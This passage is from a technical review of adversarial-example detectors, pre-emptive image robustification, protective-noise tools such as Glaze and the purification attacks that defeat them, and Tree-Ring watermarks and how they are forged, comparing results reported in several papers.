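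The round trip is also slow, and speeding it up by using fewer steps makes detection less accurate. Accuracy against PGD at 1/255 was 93.15% with the standard 1,000 denoising steps, 80.30% with 500 and 52.95% with 250. Guessing would score 50%, because half the test images were clean. At 250 steps, the detector flagged 98.2% of the attacked images but also 92.3% of the clean ones. DDIM inversion is less exact with fewer, larger steps, and its errors may hide the traces of the attack.

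Lorenz and colleagues found that a detector trained on several attacks with small perturbations worked well against larger versions of the same attacks, but they describe its transfer to unseen attacks as "very low". They also acknowledge that an attacker could bypass the detector, because it stays the same while attacks change, and they recommend it only as a complement to other defences.

### When the attacker knows about the round trip

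Lorenz and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about their detector. The closest evidence comes from DIRE, the method they adapted, which detects AI-generated images. Like their detector, DIRE turns an image into noise and back, then measures the difference between the image and its reconstruction. That difference tends to be smaller for images generated by a diffusion model.

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked DIRE and two related detectors. They trained a separate version of each detector on images from each of four generators, making twelve in all. Their white-box attacker knew the detector and the diffusion model behind it. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to nearly 0%, so the detectors mislabelled almost every image, both real and generated.

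They also tested an attacker who knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind the training images. This attacker designed perturbations against one detector and used them on another. Average detection accuracy was then between 49.27% and 52.04%, about the same as guessing. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction error, which is so faint that even a small perturbation hides it. Neither adversarial training nor diffusion-based purification helped much. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) extends the criticism to reconstruction-based detectors that need no training.

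These results do not apply directly to the detector of Lorenz and colleagues, because an attacker has to fool both that detector and the image classifier, whereas an attack on DIRE only has to change DIRE's output. But in 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that having to fool both added little difficulty. Their white-box attack on a classifier with a separate detector network fooled both every time. It needed changes about 10% larger on MNIST, and less than 5% larger on CIFAR-10, than it did without the detector. The round trip is unlikely to add much protection, because it involves no randomness and Jiang and colleagues computed gradients through it without difficulty.

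### Walgama's noise layers

Walgama's system is meant to detect images that an attacker has altered in the camera, in storage or in transit over a network, and to reject them before another model trains on or classifies them. There appears to be no later paper or independent test of the design, so the thesis's own experiments are the only evidence about it.

The system adds five or ten layers of random noise to an image, one after another. A U-Net, the type of network that many diffusion models use for denoising, then predicts the most recent layer. Its input is the noisy image plus an extra channel that indicates the current layer. The system subtracts the predicted noise and repeats the prediction and subtraction until it has removed every layer. A ResNet then classifies the denoised image as attacked or not.

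Write x for the original image, δ for the attacker's change, and n₁ to n_k for the noise layers. The U-Net receives

y = x + δ + n₁ + … + n_k

and if it predicts every layer perfectly, subtraction leaves x + δ, the attacked image exactly as it was. The ResNet can therefore detect only the attack itself or the errors that the attack causes in the U-Net's predictions. The thesis also hopes that the denoiser will purify the image, but the two aims conflict, since the more of the attack the denoiser removes, the less is left to detect.

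Walgama bases the design on the finding that attacked images come out of a diffusion model looking different. However, the system has no diffusion model in the usual sense. It adds each noise layer on top of the image without a noise schedule, which sets the proportions of image and noise that a diffusion model mixes at each step. It also takes at most ten steps, whereas the detector of Lorenz and colleagues was already close to chance at 250 steps. Their results therefore offer little support for this design, and its high accuracy needs another explanation.

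Walgama ran a preliminary check on 1,000 pictures, comparing each denoised picture with the original using standard measures of image similarity. The values differed between attacked and clean pictures. But an attacked picture already differs from the original before it reaches the U-Net, so the values would differ even if the U-Net had left the attack untouched.

The main experiments used Places365, a collection of 1.8 million pictures of places. Walgama trained the ResNet on 50,560 samples, half of them attacked, mainly with FGSM at ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Places365 tests used 10,140 images. A further set of tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with a model that classifies gender as the target. The accuracies were:

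| Test | Places365, 5 layers | Places365, 10 layers | CelebA, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise | 99.90% | 99.67% | 95.58% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 99.90% | 99.64% | 95.07% |
| PGD, 0.15 | 99.90% | 99.75% | 95.37% |
| PGD, 0.30 | 99.90% | 99.75% | 96.40% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 99.90% | 99.63% | 94.83% |
| FGSM, 0.15 | 99.90% | 99.77% | 94.92% |
| FGSM, 0.30 | 99.90% | 99.77% | 94.99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.90% | 99.53% | – |

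The five-layer version took 329 to 423 milliseconds per image and the ten-layer version 649 to 750. The abstract's claim of detection in less than half a second holds only for five layers. The PGD tests took about 90 milliseconds longer per image than the FGSM tests, although the detector does the same work in both, so the times apparently include creating the attack. Even so, about three images a second is too slow to check every frame from a vehicle's camera.

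Walgama also tried three versions with real diffusion models, but none learned to detect attacks. Walgama used a ready-made model that enlarges small pictures of faces. It took almost three minutes per picture, and the ResNet's training error had not fallen after 128 rounds. Switching to DDIM cut the time to under a minute but did not help the ResNet learn. When a smaller classifier replaced the ResNet, the error stopped falling after the first few rounds. Walgama did not test any of the three versions further.

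The thesis attributes the failure mainly to the lack of a proper noise schedule. The diffusion model may also have removed the perturbation, much as DiffPure does, because it generates the fine detail of each enlarged picture from random noise. The classifier would then have had no perturbation to detect. Because training was so short, the failure is weak evidence either way.

### What the detector may have learned

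The five-layer version made about ten errors on 10,140 images in each of the eight tests, an accuracy of about 99.90%. This uniformity is suspicious, because the tests differ greatly in strength. Lorenz and colleagues measured accuracies from 88.85% to 99.95% over a similar range of attacks.

The Carlini-Wagner result is particularly hard to explain. That attack normally makes very small changes, whereas the FGSM images used in training had changes of up to 0.3, or about 77 on the scale from 0 to 255. It is not obvious why a detector trained on such heavy noise would catch subtle changes equally well. The thesis does not report how large the Carlini-Wagner changes were.

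The make-up of the test set could partly explain the 99.90% score. The thesis does not state how many test images were clean. If none were, a detector that labelled every image as attacked would score 100%, so 99.90% would be little evidence that the detector can tell attacked images from clean ones.

Another possibility is a side effect of the attack software. Walgama applied the attacks after adding the noise layers, which can push pixel values outside the valid range. Attack software usually clips values back into that range. If only the attacked images were clipped, the ResNet could have learned to recognise clipping, and the strength of the attack would hardly matter. This is speculation, but it would be easy to settle by running clean images through the same software with a perturbation budget of zero and counting how many the detector flags.

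The budgets are also much larger than usual. The ε of 0.3 used in training is almost ten times the common 8/255, and the smallest FGSM and PGD budget in the tests, 0.05, is about 13/255. A person could often spot a change of 0.3 to every value without using a detector.

The two larger PGD budgets are also misleading, because the three PGD rows do not test three strengths of the same attack. In these tests, PGD's steps could move each value by only about 0.08 in total. If PGD started from the unaltered image, it never came near 0.15 or 0.30. If it started from a random point within the budget, as it often does, most of the change at 0.30 was random noise.

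One of the eight tests used random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of an attack, and the five-layer version again scored 99.90%. Random noise is not designed to fool a classifier, so a noisy image is not an adversarial example. Walgama counts this result as a success, but it suggests that the detector responds to any kind of noise, including the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. The thesis excludes camera noise and transmission errors from its scope, so it does not test whether the detector would accept a grainy but genuine photograph.

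The number of layers added at test time makes little difference to the five-layer version. Walgama measured an accuracy of 99.92% with one, two or three layers, 99.91% with four and 99.90% with five, a range of about two images. The ten-layer version's accuracy fell from 99.77% with ten layers to 94.08% with two, but it had trained only on images with ten, which may explain the drop.

If one layer works as well as five, zero layers might work too, but the thesis does not report testing this. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two early detectors, each a network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones without added noise or denoising. These detectors caught FGSM examples with nearly 100% accuracy. A plain ResNet might therefore have matched the thesis's results on FGSM, in which case the noise layers would only add running time.

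### Noise without a key

The noise layers also lack most features of a watermark. Walgama names the work of Quiring and colleagues as an inspiration, but the simple watermark they describe has a secret key and a detector for the pattern. Walgama's system draws the layers at random and has no key. The ResNet receives only the denoised picture, so the system does not check whether the U-Net has recovered the added layers.

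Walgama trained another version that comes closer to reading a watermark. It adds up the ten layers that the U-Net extracts and passes the sum, instead of the picture, to the ResNet. The thesis reports no test results for this version, which also has no key and does not compare the extracted noise with the original layers.

According to the thesis itself, the U-Net's input is the same whether the attack comes before or after the noise. For a given perturbation this is true, since (x + δ) + n equals (x + n) + δ. But a fragile watermark can reveal tampering only if the owner adds it before the attack, so if the order makes no difference, the noise cannot work as one.

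The thesis is also inconsistent about which system adds the noise. In some passages the sending device adds it before transmission, but in others the receiving system adds it to images that an attacker may already have altered. Noise added at that stage cannot show whether the images are intact.

A secret key alone would not fix this. If the sender and receiver used a shared key to generate the same noise layers, the receiver could subtract the exact layers without a U-Net and recover x + δ, but still could not separate the picture x from the attack δ. Checking for the noise pattern would not help much either, because the check sums over the whole image and a small perturbation barely changes the total. Added noise therefore behaves like a robust watermark, not a fragile one. For pictures sent over a network, an ordinary digital signature already reveals a change to a single bit, though it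 also fails after harmless recompression.

Walgama also uses the noise to hide the picture from anyone who intercepts it, and more layers hide it better. But the system depends on a network that can remove the noise without any secret, so an eavesdropper with a similar network could remove it too. Encryption would protect the picture far better.

### The attacker in the thesis

In the thesis, Walgama assumes that the attacker does not know the defence exists and alters the image before it reaches the noise predictor. Attacks on the noise predictor, or on the image after the noise is removed, are out of scope. Walgama justifies this assumption by arguing that, in a well-secured system, an attacker is more likely to reach the raw sensor data than the images inside the main processing pipeline.

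That may be true, but an attacker who can alter only the raw image may still know how the detector works and can choose a change that will pass it. The design is also hard to keep secret, since the thesis is public and uses public datasets and well-known networks. An attacker could train a substitute detector, as Carlini and Wagner did against detectors whose weights they did not know. They regard an attacker unaware of the defence as the weakest threat, one that any detector should handle easily.

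The random layers would probably not help, because EOT has defeated earlier defences that relied on randomness. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes how to bypass one detector that used random noise. The noise had a clear purpose in that detector, which compared the classifier's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies. Noise tends to push the scores of an attacked image back towards the correct label. Walgama's detector does not use the classifier it protects, so it cannot measure this effect.

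Nobody has tried an adaptive attack on the noise-layer design. It would probably fail, because an attacker can compute gradients through both of its networks and similar detectors have failed against adaptive attacks.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even against an unaware attacker, the value of a detector depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is attacked and that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean images. It then raises about ten false alarms for every real attack. Even if it never misses an attack, only about one alarm in eleven is genuine. In general,

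P(attacked | alarm) = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f)

where π is the share of images that are attacked, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. For half the alarms to be genuine, f has to be about as low as π, which in this example means 0.01%.

Accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 were attacked, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, which is higher than the 99.90% in the thesis.

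The false positive rates that Lorenz and colleagues report would be far too high for such a service. Their detector for PGD at 1/255 would raise about 870 false alarms per attack, and their detector for Carlini-Wagner about 1,240. Their best result was no false alarms, for FGSM at 8/255, but they tested only about 1,000 clean images. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.3% would raise no false alarms in that test about one time in twenty, yet it would raise 30 per attack in the service.

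Walgama reports neither the false positive rates nor the number of clean test images needed to calculate them. If half the Places365 images were clean and all ten or so errors were false alarms, the rate would be about 0.2%, or 20 false alarms per attack. Under the same assumptions, the rate on CelebA would be 7% to 10%, or roughly 700 to 1,000 false alarms per attack.

How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who filters a large training set can lose a few good pictures without much harm, but a vehicle that rejects good camera images may miss something on the road. A convincing test would need many more clean images. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, a developer would have to run about 30,000 of them through the detector without a false alarm, roughly three times as many as Walgama used in each Places365 test.

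## Changing an image before it is shared so that later attacks fail

Moon, An and Song (2022) make use of the fact that a picture's owner has it before an attacker does. In *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, they alter a picture slightly before its owner uploads it, so that someone who intercepts it on the way cannot make the website's classifier misread it. Their example is a social network that tags photographs automatically, where an interceptor could use a false tag to insult the person who uploaded the picture. They calculate a separate change for each picture, unlike Walgama, whose noise layers are random.

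### Moving a picture into the robust region

A classifier's robust region is the set of images whose label an attacker cannot alter with a change no larger than the budget ε. Many ordinary photographs lie outside it. One adversarially trained classifier in the tests labelled 86.72% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 51.68% when AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to 8/255. At least 35% of the pictures were therefore labelled correctly but lay outside the robust region.

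The defender also has a budget, δ, and searches within it for an image that has the right label and lies inside the robust region. Suppose the nearest image with a wrong label is 5 units from the original and the attacker can move 8, so the attack succeeds. If the defender first moves the picture 8 units directly away from that image, the gap grows to 13 and the attack falls short. Real pictures have wrong labels in many directions, and moving away from one can bring another closer. Moon and colleagues therefore pose the search as an optimisation with two levels:

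minimise over x_r the maximum over x_a of ℓ(x_a, c(x_o)), subject to ‖x_r − x_o‖ ≤ δ and ‖x_a − x_r‖ ≤ ε

Here x_o is the original picture, x_r the altered one and x_a the attacker's version of it. c(x_o) is the label the classifier gives the original, and the loss ℓ grows as the classifier's confidence in that label falls. The inner level finds the strongest attack on a given altered picture. The outer level finds the altered picture for which the strongest attack does the least damage. Adversarial training has the same two levels, but it adjusts the network's weights instead of the picture.

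The algorithm attacks the current version of the picture with PGD, backpropagates the loss through the PGD steps, adjusts the picture to lower the loss, and repeats. This requires full access to the classifier, so users would depend on the website to provide the model or run the tool. Because users rarely label their own pictures, the algorithm protects whatever label the classifier gives the original, which means that a misclassified picture will normally stay misclassified.

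### An attacker who has to guess the original

Moon and colleagues tested two attackers, both with complete knowledge of the classifier. The grey-box attacker does not know the image has been altered and attacks it as if it were the original. The white-box attacker knows the algorithm that altered the image, runs it in reverse to estimate the original, and attacks that estimate. Both attackers had the same budget as the defender. The table gives the accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers under AutoAttack.

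| Test | Altered, no attack | Unaltered, attacked | Altered, attacker unaware | Altered, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 86.72% | 51.68% | 81.70% | 86.72% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 90.85% | 71.21% | 83.56% | 79.48% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 56.24% | 27.52% | 47.14% | 56.24% |
| ImageNet, L2, 3.0 | 55.05% | 27.58% | 43.32% | 37.49% |

The gains over the unaltered pictures are large. But the L∞ results look odd: the aware attacker knows more than the unaware one, yet does no damage. This is because Moon and colleagues measure the unaware attacker's budget from the altered picture but the aware attacker's from the original, which that attacker has never seen. Under the L∞ rule, an attack counts as a failure if even one colour value is over the limit.

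That rule is hard to justify. A perturbation budget is meant to keep changes too small for people to notice, but the defender discards the original, so recipients cannot compare the image with it. Without the rule, the aware attacker could use the same attack as the unaware one, so accuracy would be at most 81.70% on CIFAR-10 and 47.14% on ImageNet.

The L2 tests are more informative. In these tests the aware attacker did better than the unaware one, but accuracy was still 8 to 10 points higher than without the protection. The attacker's success depends largely on how well they can recover the original. Reconstruction worked well when the defender's search started from the original picture, but considerably less well when the search started from a random point within the budget. With a random start, about 80% of the reconstructions in one CIFAR-10 test ended up near the edge of the permitted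 distance from the original, which left the attacker little room for the attack itself.

The choice of attack also matters. On ImageNet, under the L∞ rule, the unaware attacker reduced accuracy to 55.79% with PGD and 47.14% with AutoAttack. The defender's search uses PGD to model the attacker, so the altered picture probably resists PGD better than it resists other attacks.

Moon and colleagues also trained classifiers for this use. During training, they first altered each picture to make the classifier more confident, then attacked the altered picture, so the classifier had to be robust only around altered pictures. In the ImageNet L2 test, accuracy rose from 55.05% to 61.60% without an attack and from 37.49% to 47.54% against the aware attacker.

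The method also increases the share of images that randomised smoothing can certify as correctly classified. Certified accuracy rose from 55.58% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, and from 12.68% to 27.89% on ImageNet at a radius of 3. The guarantee covers changes within the certified radius of the altered image, so an attacker who recovers the original and starts from there may end up outside it.

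### Undoing the protective change

The method is slow, and it requires the classifier that will label the image. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*. Their defence, MSPD, calculates the change on a small, adversarially trained substitute network and relies on the protection transferring to other classifiers. A separate, more accurate classifier supplies the label. MSPD first changes the image in one step to make the substitute more confident in this label, then calculates the direction in which an attack would move the image and moves it the opposite way.

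On a data-centre GPU, MSPD took 0.02 seconds to protect a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with about 34 seconds for the older method of Moon and colleagues. Across ten classifiers that neither defence had used, average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 61.0% on unprotected pictures, 73.1% with the older method and 78.3% with MSPD. The 8/255 limit applied to changes from the protected picture, so the final image could differ from the original by up to 16/255.

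Part of that gain may have little to do with attacks. Average accuracy on clean pictures also rose, from 90.3% to 94.2%, probably because the helper classifier is more accurate than many of the tested classifiers and its label helps them correctly classify some pictures they would otherwise get wrong.

Unlike Moon and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who first undoes the protection and does not have to stay close to an unseen original. The attacker applies the same defence to the protected picture a second time. The second change resembles the first, so subtracting it from the protected picture gives a close estimate of the original:

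estimate = protected picture − (picture protected twice − protected picture)

The attack requires the defender's exact network and settings. With them, it reduced MSPD's accuracy on one classifier from 86.3% to 76.2%, compared with 74.0% for images that were never protected. The accuracy of a faster, two-round version of Moon and colleagues' method fell from 80.5% to 73.6%, which left no benefit.

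Wang and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic. They found that the reversal failed when the attacker had to train a similar network rather than use the defender's. JPEG compression and DiffPure also failed to remove the protection, though they distorted the pictures. The defender's network therefore works somewhat like a watermark's key. But the networks in their experiments are public, and they acknowledge that an attacker could use public models for the reversal, so they suggest that defenders train private ones.

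A more basic limit is that the target classifier must already be fairly robust. Against PGD at 8/255, an ordinary classifier without adversarial training had 0.0% accuracy on unprotected pictures and 0.4% on pictures protected by MSPD. Accuracy was only 0.6% even when the defender used that same classifier to calculate the change. An ordinary classifier seems to have almost no robust region that the defender's changes can reach. Pre-emptive protection can strengthen a website's own defences, but users cannot rely on it where the website has none.

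### Protective noise against image generators

Other tools alter pictures before publication to make an AI system fail. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys these tools, which the owner of a picture uses to attack an unwanted AI system. PhotoGuard, introduced in 2023, adds a perturbation to a photograph so that diffusion-based editors produce poor results when someone tries to edit it.

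Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, is meant to stop others from training an image generator to imitate an artist's style. It targets the encoder, the part of a model such as Stable Diffusion that compresses each picture. Glaze changes the picture so that its compressed version resembles work in a different style, and a model trained on such pictures learns that style instead of the artist's. Mist, a similar tool, also targets the encoder. Anti-DreamBooth, designed to prevent fake pictures of a particular person, disrupts the denoising network instead.

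In *Watermark-embedded Adversarial Examples for Copyright Protection against Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Takahashi and Kataoka (2024) add noise to a picture so that the artist's name appears in whatever a diffusion model produces from it. They train a small network to generate this noise, which brings the picture's compressed version close to that of a watermark image showing the name in white on black. The training penalises changes more heavily where the letters are, so that the name does not show in the protected picture. Training takes two to three minutes with five to ten sample pictures, and the network then protects each picture in 0.2 seconds.

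The test used paintings and a diffusion model that made new versions of them. The correlation between the generated pictures and the watermark was 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.09 for Mist. Precision, a measure of how closely the generated pictures resemble the originals, fell from 0.85 to 0.03.

This watermark is unusual because people can read it directly and it has no key or detector. Anyone could train such a network with any name, so a name in a generated picture does not prove who made the original. The noise also works only if it reaches the diffusion model's encoder largely intact.

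### What happened once people treated the noise

*Glaze* (2023) tested its own protection against some countermeasures in which an imitator transforms the protected pictures, for example by adding noise. Artists still judged the protection successful more than 87.4% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a model trained on noisy pictures learns to generate noisy pictures, which are poor imitations.

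This protection can fail if an imitator removes the added noise. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They applied Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth to work by ten artists, treated the protected pictures in four ways, and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. The most effective treatment added further noise and then used a diffusion model made for enlarging pictures, which has learned to remove such noise. This form of purification uses ready-made tools and requires no knowledge of how the protection works.

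People then compared the imitations with ones from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, they would prefer each kind half the time. For each of the three tools, after the best treatment, they preferred the imitation from protected pictures more than 40% of the time for the median artist. Glaze was weak even without treatment. With a standard training script that differed slightly from the one Glaze's developers had used, people preferred 30% of the imitations from protected pictures. The developers' figures had implied at most 10%.

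Hönig and colleagues used crowdworkers as judges because most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might notice faults that other people miss, but most customers are not artists either, and an imitation that satisfies them can take work away from an artist.

Glaze's developers had already faced a similar attack, a purification method called IMPRESS. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued that it had little effect for artists who were not already famous enough to feature in the model's original training data. Hönig and colleagues tested whether their own best treatment had the same limitation and found almost no difference, with success rates of 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones.

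The Glaze developers acknowledge on their website that the newer attack had significant results against version 1.1, and say that version 2.1 is more resistant because they learned from it. In a separate note, they add that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists. Hönig and colleagues also found large differences between artists, but see them as a weakness because artists can't use the tools to check how well their own work is protected. They had also found version 2.0 ineffective, and they expect new attacks on 2.1.

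Another such attack, *LightShed*, presented in 2025, uses the protection tools themselves, which anyone can download, to produce protected examples. It learns from these what the noise looks like and removes it from other pictures. It detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade, a related tool meant to corrupt a model's training, without flagging any untreated ones, and it also worked against Glaze. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025), people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total.

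Attackers may no longer need a specialised method. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need …*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) prompted general-purpose image models to clean up protected pictures. This worked against six protection schemes of different kinds and did better than the specialised attacks they compared it with, including LightShed on pictures protected by Mist. As a defence, they also built their cleaning model into the calculation of the protective noise for two schemes, but the model still removed the noise easily.

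The noise works better against people who are not trying to remove it. In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) tested PhotoGuard, Mist and two similar methods against a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. They scored how closely each edited picture resembled the original, where 1 means identical. After one edit, unprotected pictures scored 0.729 on average and those protected by PhotoGuard scored 0.453, so the noise disrupted the editor. They conclude that routine processing such as JPEG compression and blurring generally does not defeat the protection.

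Part of their evidence for that is indirect, because in the tests of single operations they compressed or blurred the protected pictures and compared them with the originals without then running the editor. In their more convincing tests, which mixed processing and editing, protected pictures consistently ended up less similar to the original than unprotected ones that had gone through the same steps. Protective noise may therefore still stop a casual user who edits a photograph without noticing the protection.

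### A fixed picture and a later attacker

Artists who use Glaze have to choose the noise before they know which model or treatment an imitator will use. An imitator can download the picture, try several treatments and keep the best result, or store the picture until a better tool appears. Waiting is likely to help the imitator, because Pleimling and colleagues found that larger and more advanced image models removed protections more effectively.

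An update to the tool helps only with new pictures. Artists can protect an old picture again and replace it on their own website, but Hönig and colleagues point out that the earlier version may survive in an internet archive. Even a few weakly protected pictures can help an imitator who otherwise has only well-protected ones. A tool that does not work can also leave artists worse off than no tool if they publish pictures they would otherwise have withheld.

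In adversarial machine learning, attackers who act after a defence is in place have usually beaten it, but tests of protective noise do not always account for such attackers. Zhang and colleagues rated 34 methods for protecting pictures from generative models and found that 18 had been tested against a countermeasure designed to weaken them. They counted these tests regardless of the result. PhotoGuard was among the methods tested only under fixed conditions.

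The defence of Moon and colleagues is in a better position than Glaze, where the imitator's model acts last. In their defence, the website that classifies the picture acts last and is on the owner's side, so it can replace its classifier after someone discovers a new attack. Pictures altered for the old classifier may lose some of their protection because the new one has a different robust region, but the transfer that Wang and colleagues measured suggests that they would keep much of it if the new classifier is also robust.

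A watermark's owner cannot change the mark in a picture that is already in circulation, but can improve the detector, for instance so that it recognises marks in cropped or compressed copies. This helps only if enough of the mark survives to be detected.

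## Tree-Ring: a watermark in the starting noise of a generated image

Glaze and similar tools alter an existing picture, but the owner of an image generator can add a watermark before the picture is generated. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) write a pattern of rings into the starting noise of each picture. The pattern withstands a good deal of editing because it influences the whole composition. However, someone with one marked picture and an ordinary diffusion model can easily copy the pattern, making unrelated pictures test as marked.

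### Writing and reading the rings

The Fourier transform breaks an array of numbers into waves of different lengths. Each wave has a coefficient, a complex number that gives its strength and the position of its peaks. In the usual arrangement, the coefficients near the centre belong to long waves, which make up the coarse structure of the array, and those near the edge belong to short ones.

To mark a picture, the generator's owner draws random starting noise, takes its Fourier transform, and overwrites the coefficients in a small circle around the centre with a secret pattern, the key. The owner then transforms the array back and generates the picture as usual, so the model needs no retraining. In the main version of Tree-Ring, the key's coefficients have the same value at the same distance from the centre, so they form rings. Wen and colleagues draw these values from a bell curve, because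 a key that looked very unlike random noise could spoil the picture.

With a radius of 10, the circle holds 317 coefficients, about 2% of those in Stable Diffusion's starting noise. The others stay random, so one key can mark any number of different pictures.

To test a picture, the owner uses DDIM inversion to estimate its starting noise and takes the Fourier transform of the estimate. The detector then measures the average distance from the key:

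distance = (1/|M|) · Σ |k_i − y_i|, summed over all i in M

Here M is the set of coefficients in the circle, k_i is the key's value for coefficient i, and y_i is the value recovered from the picture. A short distance means the picture is probably marked. The owner rarely knows which prompt produced a picture, so the inversion uses an empty one. The resulting estimate is less exact, but usually still good enough.

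### From a distance to a p-value

A distance is hard to interpret on its own, so Wen and colleagues convert it into a p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would match the key at least this well by chance. They assume that the coefficients recovered from an unmarked picture follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², which they estimate from the picture itself. The published detector treats the two parts of each complex coefficient as separate numbers, which gives n = 634, and calculates

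η = Σ (k_i − y_i)² / σ² and λ = Σ k_i² / σ²

In an unmarked picture, y_i is independent of the key, so (k_i − y_i)² averages k_i² + σ². The sum η should therefore be close to n + λ, with a standard deviation of √(2n + 4λ). Its exact distribution is noncentral chi-squared. The p-value is the probability that an unmarked picture would give an η at least as low as the one observed.

For example, the unmarked pictures in *Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) had an average λ of about 998, so the η expected by chance is 634 + 998 = 1,632, with a standard deviation of 73. Their average η was 1,624, and a picture with these values has a p-value of about 0.46. The marked pictures had an average λ of 1,317, so the η expected by chance is 1,951, with a standard deviation of 81. Their average η was 1,097, more than ten standard deviations lower, which corresponds to a p-value below 10⁻³³.

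The detector reports a mark when the p-value is below a threshold. For SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, a threshold of 0.0261 gave a false positive rate of 1%. Exact p-values would have given 2.6%, so the test is slightly conservative in that range. A p-value like 10⁻³³ is too small to check by counting false positives, and it depends entirely on the bell-curve assumption. Even a correct p-value can only rule out a chance match, so a forged mark can still pass the test.

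### Why the pattern survives editing

*ROBIN* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2024) found that the early steps of generation establish what the picture shows and the late steps refine its details. The rings are present from the first step and consist of long waves, so they affect the layout, such as where objects stand. A viewer cannot tell that anything is unusual, because other random noise would also have given a slightly different layout.

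A Tree-Ring picture differs greatly from its unmarked counterpart. Huang and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 15.37 decibels between the two, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 17% of the full range of pixel values. A mark that changed a finished picture this much would be plainly visible. The change is acceptable in Tree-Ring because the unmarked counterpart is never generated.

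JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, and added noise spreads over waves of all lengths, so little of it falls on the 317 coefficients that hold the watermark. Both leave the image's layout alone, so inversion recovers much the same long waves. Regeneration redraws fine detail but also largely keeps the composition. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) note in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* that an earlier regeneration attack removed many watermarks but failed against Tree-Ring.

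The rings are meant to help the watermark survive rotation. Rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after it turns. However, the detector works on a compressed version of the picture, whose Fourier transform does not necessarily rotate with the picture.

### The designers' tests

The original 2023 results cover only ordinary editing. Wen and colleagues generated 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures per run with Stable Diffusion 2 and applied six kinds of edit. They report the AUC, the probability that a random marked picture scores higher than a random unmarked one (guessing gives 0.5).

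| Edit | Tree-Ring | RivaGAN, an earlier watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| Blur | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| Added noise | 0.944 | 0.888 |
| Change of brightness | 0.983 | 0.963 |
| Crop and rescale | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| Rotation by 75 degrees | 0.935 | 0.173 |

Tree-Ring's average AUC was 0.975, but a detector with a high AUC can still miss many marked images. At a false positive rate of 1%, Tree-Ring's detector found an average of 69.4% of the marked images across the same conditions. RivaGAN's detector found 44.8%.

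A later paper, *Invisible Watermarks* (2024), did not reproduce the result for rotation. It closely matched the original scores for unedited and blurred pictures but measured an AUC of 0.463 after rotation, slightly worse than guessing. Other versions of Stable Diffusion and other samplers gave similar results. According to Tamim and colleagues, the paper's explanation is that rotating the pixels does not rotate the compressed picture in the same way.

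The attacker in the original paper obtains marked pictures from an online service and edits them to remove the mark, without access to the model. Wen and colleagues call this person a forger, but they do not test whether an attacker can add a mark to someone else's picture. They saw keeping the model secret as an advantage, because only its owner can run the inversion and check for a mark, but attackers have since forged marks without the owner's model.

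### Many pictures lead back to the same noise

The same starting noise gives a different picture for every prompt. The detector inverts each picture with an empty prompt and must still find the key, so very different pictures must lead back to similar noise. Jain and colleagues call the set of compressed pictures that test positive for a given key its "watermark region". Someone can forge the watermark on an unrelated picture by moving its compressed version into that region.

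To show that the region exists, Jain and colleagues found a flat boundary that perfectly separated the compressed versions of 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures. Unmarked pictures began to test as marked when moved across this boundary. That change is better evidence than the separation, which proves little alone because a flat boundary can almost always separate 2,000 points in a space with more than 16,000 dimensions.

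The region has to be large, because a detector that accepted only the exact starting noise would reject genuine pictures after slight compression. It would even reject untouched ones, because inversion is inexact. Accepting a large region makes Tree-Ring robust, but it also lets a forger pass the detector without matching the starting noise exactly.

### Forgery from a single marked picture

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, presented at a leading computer-vision conference in 2025. Their attacker has one marked picture and a public diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, but doesn't have the key or the owner's model. The attacker inverts the picture with the public model to get a rough estimate of its starting noise.

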